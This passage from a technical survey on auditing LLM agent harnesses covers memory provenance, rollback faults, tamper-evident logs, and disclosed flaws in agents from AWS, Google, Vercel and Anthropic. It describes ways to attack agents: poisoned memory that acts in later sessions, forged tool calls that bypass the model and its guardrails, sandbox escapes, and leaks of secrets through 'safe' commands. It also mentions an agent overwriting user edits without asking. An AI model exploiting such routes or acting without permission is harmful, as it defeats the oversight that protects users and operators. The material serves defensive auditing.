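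Consolidation merges and rewrites entries in long-term memory. For example, a harness might store a claim from a supplier's page that invoices should go to a new bank account. If the harness drops the source, a later session may treat the claim as the company's own instruction. Another cited study found this loss of source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each entry with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

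Rollback returns an agent to an earlier state, but may not remove all of the newer state. The server that runs the model can keep a cache of text it has already processed, called the KV cache. If the harness removes an abandoned attempt from the conversation but the server keeps it in the cache, the attempt can still influence the model. One study found that this changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the removed text. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open after an abandoned attempt.

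| Transfer | Possible failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The summary drops a name, number or rule | Code compares identifiers before and after; a model checks that each saved rule is still there, and code blocks or repairs the summary if not |
| Consolidation | An entry loses its source, or an outdated entry remains | Code traces each entry to its sources and looks for withdrawn entries; a model assigns the authority label |
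| Rollback | Files return to an earlier state, but memory, approvals or the server's cache do not | Code compares the identifiers of all the snapshots with that of the cache |

Some commercial model providers hide the state of their cache. With these providers, the harness can only record that it could not check the cache and resend the conversation in a way that avoids the old cache.

The checks that use only code take little time and storage. The median time to check a transfer was 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds for seven of the eight types, and 81.6 microseconds for the eighth, compaction. The average record was 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the model calls that some checks need and the storage of full texts and screenshots.

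Shah and Kathrotia tested detection on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with an inserted fault. They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with traces in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs flagged | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 28 of 120 | 42 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 | 0 | 20 of 120 |
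| Transfer records, checks in code only | 110 of 120 | 0 | 110 of 120 |
| Transfer records, all checks | 118 of 120 | 0 | 118 of 120 |

Checks written in code missed only cases where the summary dropped a rule but kept every name and number. The links between a piece of text and its sources were the most useful part of the records. Without them, the system located the right step in 48.3% of faulty runs, down from 98.3%.

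The comparison favours the new records because they were designed to expose the kinds of faults that were inserted. These faults came in six families of 20, including dropped rules, reused approvals and incomplete rollbacks. The other two formats lack the necessary fields, so they could hardly have done well. The test shows that the extra fields are enough to find such faults, but not how often the faults occur or how many real failures would fall outside the six families. The system still needs testing with live models on real workloads.

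### Logs that reveal tampering

Someone who wants to hide an action may alter the log afterwards. In a tamper-evident log, each record contains a hash of the one before it. If someone edits record 50, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in record 51. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate the later hashes, so a copy of the latest hash should be kept where the intruder cannot change it.

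Shah and Kathrotia describe two systems that apply this to agents. Agent Flight Recorder chains the records of an agent's actions and can publish a combined hash on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records, and added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. AEGIS intercepts tool calls, holds risky ones for human approval and adds each decision to a signed chain. Neither system records compaction, consolidation or the state of the model's server.

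An intact log chain can still omit events, because it protects only what the harness recorded. If a background job sends scheduled emails without going through the logging code, the log won't include them. An auditor can find the missing emails by comparing the agent's log with the mail server's. An attacker might also plant text in a web page that imitates a record of the page's source. The harness should therefore label each tool result with its source when the tool returns, and ignore any claim about the source in the text.

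### Linking capabilities to events

Runtime records show what an agent did, while the bill of materials described in the section on source code lists the parts it could use. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a graph called Agent-BOM. One layer contains lasting parts such as models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. The other records what happened during a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Links between the layers show, for example, which action used which tool. Labels give sources, permissions and whether the user confirmed an action.

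An audit of the graph has four steps. Suppose the office assistant has emailed an unknown address:

1. The auditor finds the email in the graph.
2. Following the links backwards leads to a memory entry, and from there to a supplier's page that the assistant read last week.
3. Following the links forwards from the memory entry shows which other actions it influenced.
4. The labels show whether the user approved the email and whether the assistant had permission to use the mail tool.

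A log of one session would not have been enough, because the page entered in an earlier session. A list of tools would show that the assistant can send email, but not that it did.

Some links in such a graph are more reliable than others. Harness code can record that an action used a tool or that a tool returned a page, but a link from the model's reasoning to an action depends on what the model wrote about its reasoning, which may be wrong. An auditor should therefore use links from reasoning to decide where to look, and rely on recorded calls and state changes to establish what happened.

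Li and colleagues built a plugin for the agent OpenClaw and used it to reconstruct four attack scenarios, which together covered all ten OWASP categories for agents. In one, poisoned memory took effect in a later session. These cases show that the graph can represent complicated attacks, but not how often it would omit a link or identify the wrong source in an ordinary run, where the auditor doesn't know in advance what the attacker did.

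## Bug reports and disclosed flaws in shipped agents

Users describe failures of shipped agents in public issue trackers, and developers and security researchers publish advisories about flaws that an attacker could exploit. These reports over-represent visible failures, so their counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of flaw is.

### Failures that users notice

Chen and colleagues studied agent-reactive bugs, starting with all 32,373 issues in the public trackers of Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI up to April 2026. They filtered out feature requests and bugs that could not involve a model call, which left 11,288 issues. Of these, they kept the 3,037 that had enough discussion or a linked code change, and two people read them. In 255 of those, the failure depended on a particular response from the model.

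| What the user saw | Issues |
|---|---|
| A plausible but wrong result | 108 |
| A crash, or a session that could not continue | 71 |
| A raw error message in place of an answer | 34 |
| The same action repeated without progress | 33 |
| No response | 9 |

The most common triggers were a model that did not follow an instruction (67 issues), a tool argument with an unexpected value (62) and a reply in a format the parser could not handle (49). The effect of an unexpected argument depended on the harness. It led to a crash in 11 of 12 LangChain issues, a retry loop in 13 of 29 Gemini-CLI issues and a raw error message in five of seven CrewAI issues. Chen and colleagues trace these differences to how each harness treats a failed call. LangChain often passes on the exception, Gemini-CLI returns the error to the model for another attempt, and CrewAI shows the error to the user. An auditor can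 therefore test a harness's error handling without a model by giving it a recorded bad call and observing what the code does.

Users sometimes report a security flaw as a mere nuisance. One Gemini-CLI user found words missing from a commit message, the note that describes a change to code. The model had put those words between backticks, and the harness passed the message to a shell, which treats text between backticks as a command. Command injection (CWE-78) has the same cause, and taint analysis can find this kind of flow from model output to a shell.

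In a Codex issue, a command timed out and the harness stopped the command's main process, but a child process survived and kept the output channel open, so the harness kept waiting for the output to end. The termination proof in *Bounded Loops* assumes that every call returns, but this call didn't. A test with a tool that never responds might have revealed the problem, but only if the tool also left a child process behind.

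The 108 wrong results include only those somebody noticed, usually by comparing the agent's claims with files or logs, so the true share is probably higher. The selection rules also differed between projects. An issue from Codex or Gemini-CLI needed a linked code change or comments from three people other than its author, while one from LangChain needed both. Crashes made up 79% of the LangChain issues and 2% of the Codex issues. The rules may explain part of that gap, because developers can fix a crash more easily than a vague complaint, which makes a linked change more likely. The study doesn't cover Claude Code or other closed products.

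Chen and colleagues also found that users wanted the harness repaired in 168 of the 255 issues, where they either wrote a code change or complained about it. Developers merged a harness change in 62 issues and blamed the model in 39. They made no decision in most issues, taking no clear position in 116 and not responding in 38. Only 19 issues had users who blamed the harness and developers who blamed the model.

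In one of those 19 issues, Codex had overwritten a user's edits to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying a patch. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this, and that the problem needed a change to the model. Whichever remedy is right, comparing the file before and after the call would have revealed the lost edits.

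Some merged fixes add new risks. For example, LangChain's developers loosened a parser that expected YES or NO so that it would no longer crash on "Not relevant (NO)". But a parser that accepts more replies is also more likely to misread one.

Trackers also omit bugs that no user has encountered. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) presents HarnessTester, which generates tests for harness code. It found 122 real bugs in the latest releases of several agents, using 100 functions selected from each. Only 34 of the bugs (28%) were already known, and developers have confirmed 69 of the other 88. The share of all harness bugs that trackers hold may differ from 28%, because generated tests may find bugs that users rarely trigger. Still, a short list of open issues is weak evidence that a harness works well.

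### Weaknesses in security advisories

Security advisories cover flaws that an attacker could use, whether or not any user has noticed them. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention LLM-related terms. About 65% were rated high or critical in severity, and about a fifth had no fix when the team collected them.

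The most frequent weakness was code injection (CWE-94), with 24 advisories. Two closely related entries for command injection had 22 and 19, unsafe deserialization (turning stored data back into program objects without checking it) had 22, and path traversal had 18. Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to LLM systems. This agrees with MITRE's observation that many AI vulnerabilities stem from common weaknesses, but the method makes this result more likely, because advisory writers choose labels from an existing catalogue. The catalogue does include an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, but it is not among the ten most frequent labels.

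The team then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories using OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications, allowing several labels each. Supply chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also involved excessive agency, for example when hostile text reaches a tool that has more power than it needs.

The advisory counts are not good evidence that prompt injection matters less than OWASP's ranking suggests. An advisory lists a package and its affected versions, which suits a missing check in code better than a model's tendency to follow hostile text. The supply chain label is also broad, since it covers ordinary flaws in plugins and orchestration code as well as malicious packages. Many of the 295 advisories found by the keyword search don't concern agent software. Of these, 35 are for packages unrelated to LLMs,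 and others are for programs that run models, such as vLLM.

Two flaws that Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed in 2026 show that agent software can have conventional weaknesses. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), a function that installs Python packages used an incomplete blocklist to clean package names before putting them into a shell command. A later AWS bulletin (2026) announces a further fix and advises anyone who cannot upgrade not to pass the function untrusted or model-generated input. Taint analysis would find the route from the model to the shell, but a scanner that accepts the blocklist as a sanitiser might rank the finding too low to report, as Agent Audit does with the type check on the calculator.

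The second flaw, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), is in a tool that sends web requests. An operator could restrict a credential to approved hosts, but the model could choose a proxy, an intermediate server that relays the request. Restricting the hosts did not ensure that the proxy was safe. Adam and colleagues generate synopses of tools written in Rust. A similar synopsis of this tool would list the proxy setting among the inputs that influence network traffic, and a reviewer could then ask who controls it.

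### Changes from one release to the next

An update can introduce a flaw into an agent that has already passed an audit. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much updates alone can change an agent. The study tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, with the same model throughout. Each release attempted the same 50 software problems twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

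The share of problems solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend, but costs rose. The first nine releases used an average of about 391,000 tokens per task (the pieces of text a model processes, which providers charge for), while the latest used about 668,000. One update, released a day after its predecessor, raised token use by 52% while the success rate stayed at 26%. It included a rewrite of the search tools and a change to how the harness presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which checked whether the code worked but not how well the agent performed.

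The rise in token use is much better established than individual changes in the success rate, which are harder to interpret. Two runs of the same release on the same problem gave different outcomes 12.3% of the time. At that rate, two equally good releases would differ by seven percentage points or more in about one comparison in twenty. Ben Sghaier and colleagues link a fall of about seven points in version 0.5.0 to a change in how the harness translates the model's tool calls. Their explanation is plausible, but among 34 pairs of successive releases, chance alone would produce one or two changes of that size.

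Qwen Code had 288 releases in 201 days. Most seem to be test builds, but the roughly 44 stable versions still average one every four or five days. Many coding agents update themselves or prompt users to update, so the version an auditor examined may be out of use within a week.

Reading the source code would not have predicted the 52% increase. A developer could have caught it by running a small, fixed set of tasks on each new version with the same model and comparing the number of tokens and tool calls. The study covers one harness, one model and one kind of task, and it did not test guardrails. But a weakened guardrail could go unnoticed in a similar way, because tests that only check whether permitted calls succeed will still pass when the harness stops refusing a forbidden one.

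### Tool calls that no model made

In August 2026, researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel at the Black Hat USA security conference. The Hacker News (2026) reports that each product could run a tool without checking that a model's turn had authorised the call, though the conditions for an attack differed.

| Product | What an attacker needed | What the code failed to check | Repair |
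|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's AgentCore harness | An authenticated account | Whether a tool call in the request came from the model | The service rejects tool calls written by the caller |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | A way to add events to the session history | Whether an approval matched a call that was waiting for one | The kit compares the approval with the original call |
| Vercel's harness packages for Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in the sandbox | Whether the model had requested the call | Each request needs a single-use authorisation |

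AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) reports that a user could run the tools configured on a harness while bypassing the model and its security controls. Harnesses with no tools configured were not at risk. AWS fixed the service on its own servers by 31 July, so customers did not need to install anything.

The flaw in Google's kit affected the guardrail itself. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), the kit did not verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. Without that last check, the office assistant could send a different email after the user approved a note to Dana.

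The flaws in Vercel's packages resemble the weak path check in `read_file`. A relay passes tool requests from the sandbox to the host computer. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* reports that the relay trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved script. Untrusted code can pass such a check. According to NVD, the repaired relay accepts a request only if the tool and its input match an event from the model.

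The pessimistic assumption that a model may emit any call already covers part of this problem. If code enforces every rule on every call, an attacker who writes a call directly can do no more than one who fully manipulates the model. Agents are most at risk when their rules exist only in the system prompt or in a filter on the model's replies, since neither has any effect when the model doesn't run. Intercepting every call would not by itself have stopped an attacker from exploiting the AWS flaw, because the harness dispatched the forged call like any other. A proof that Google's kit never runs a sensitive tool without approval would have given false assurance if it assumed the session history was genuine.

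AgentFuzz and similar tools would probably have missed all three flaws, because they look for messages that persuade a model to make a call. Other kinds of audit had a better chance:

- Reading the source code could have revealed the AWS flaw. Ingber and Ivgi say that the AgentCore harness builds on Strands, an open-source library from AWS, and a comment in the Strands code describes the same shortcut past the model.
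- A model checker could have found Google's flaw by treating the session history as data that an attacker may write. The counterexample would have been an approval with no matching call.
- A live test could have exposed Vercel's flaw by sending a harmless request from inside the sandbox while no model was running.
- In all three products, a log that stores the model's raw output next to each tool call would show a call with no output behind it.

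The advisories contain no information on whether anyone used these flaws before they were repaired. The severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 for Google, 8.6 for AWS and 6.3 for Vercel, rate how bad an attack could be, not how often one happens. CVE numbers are also an unreliable count of flaws. Google repaired a second way to run tools without the model in the same release, and that flaw has no number of its own. The public records contain mistakes too, as with one of the CVEs from the AgentLens audit. For example, the entry for Vercel's Codex package begins with the name of the OpenCode package.

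### Disputes over who must add a check

AWS repaired its own service but left the shortcut in Strands. In April, a contributor had proposed removing it and warned that outsiders might be able to inject tool calls, but the project closed the proposal in June without merging it. The Hacker News cites the two researchers as saying that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. In the Strands documentation, AWS now warns developers to build the message history from their own application, not from input that a caller can influence. An application that follows this advice isn't exposed, but one that accepts structured messages from outsiders may be.

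A larger dispute concerns MCP. In its local transport, STDIO, an agent starts an MCP server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. The configuration must therefore contain the command that starts the server, such as the `npx` line in the office assistant's settings, and anyone who can change that command can run programs on the machine.

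The security firm OX Security found what it regards as a design flaw in Anthropic's official MCP code, on which many other products depend. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the firm's researchers began with GPT Researcher, a program that let users supply the command for an MCP server. The command ran on the machine hosting GPT Researcher even if no MCP server started, and the researchers traced the cause to Anthropic's code. OX Security argues that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix a danger in a library they trust. Its researchers say they ran commands on six live company services, made more than 30 disclosures and obtained ten CVE numbers.

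Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and not a valid vulnerability, because changing the configuration file requires the user's explicit permission. LangChain, whose MCP adapter GPT Researcher uses, also called it expected behaviour. Anthropic has since advised caution with STDIO adapters and maintains that developers are responsible for securing their own code.

Anthropic's argument works when a person configures an agent on their own laptop, but not when customers enter the command into a form on a hosted product. As with Aider's request to an internal address, a user's consent does not excuse harm to the hosting company's server.

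OX Security has identified a real danger for hosted products, but a product's developer can remove it by not letting customers choose the command. Anthropic could also make the default safer, for example by having the library accept only listed commands unless a developer turns the restriction off. Anthropic could not remove the command altogether without removing the local transport. The figure of 200,000 servers at risk, which ITPro attributes to the report, also calls for caution, because a server that uses MCP is exposed to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

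An auditor can answer that question for a particular product without settling the dispute, by using taint analysis to trace whether anything from a web request, a customer's settings or a model reaches the function that starts a local MCP server. The auditor may have to mark that function as a sink by hand, because the code that starts the program is inside the library, and a scanner that reads only the product's own code will miss it.

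### Safe commands and public output

A harness can also leak data even when each check's result is defensible. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in workflows that respond automatically to outside contributions to a software project. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* gives his account of the results.

In Anthropic's workflow, one part of the harness approved commands it classified as safe, and another published their output by default. As with `read_file`, a command that changes nothing can still output a secret. The damage happens when the harness publishes that output, a step the approval did not account for.

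Anthropic paid Meged for his findings and fixed the flaws over several rounds. He says that each fix resolved the flaw he had reported, but that he also learned from it where to look next. In the last round, by his account, he recovered secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had covered. He recommends that a harness check again when it uses a result, instead of relying on an earlier label such as "read-only".

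Ordinary taint analysis might have missed this leak, because it would follow the outsider's text to the command, find an approval there and perhaps report nothing. The auditor needs a second search that starts from the secrets and looks for every place where output leaves the harness. The auditor can also test for leaks by running the workflow with a dummy password and searching everything it publishes. That search must cover encoded forms of the password, since the output may contain one.

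Help Net Security concludes that any organisation running one of these agents with its default settings has the same exposure. This goes further than its evidence, which describes leaked secrets for only one of the three vendors, Anthropic. An organisation's risk also depends on which secrets its workflow can read, who can start the workflow and which patches it has installed.

### Isolation that exists only in the settings

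Meged tested Gemini CLI with the security settings that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. One of the restrictions had no effect when the agent ran a command. The resulting advisory has a severity of 10.0, the highest possible. An auditor who reviewed only the configuration would have approved this installation, because the restriction was in the settings.

The sandbox in OpenAI's Codex protects a list of paths, but when several stages of a workflow share a workspace, one stage can write something that the next accepts as trusted. Even if the sandbox enforces its list perfectly, it does not protect files missing from the list.

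Vercel's flaw was a third way for isolation to fail, since the sandbox confined untrusted code but the relay let that code use tools on the host. In all three products, the documentation or the settings would have led an auditor to expect a boundary that the running system did not fully provide. An audit report that assumes a sandbox works should therefore include the results of tests made inside the deployed agent's own environment. With harmless markers in place of real secrets, the auditor can:

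- request a forbidden address on a server that the auditor controls, and check that server's log
- try to read a dummy file outside the permitted folders, through the shell as well as through the file tool
- write a marker in one stage of a workflow and see whether a later stage loads it
- ask for a host tool while no model is running.

These tests take minutes, so the auditor can repeat them after every update. They should run with the same account, network and settings as the live agent, because a copy on the auditor's laptop may have a firewall or a file permission that the company's server lacks.
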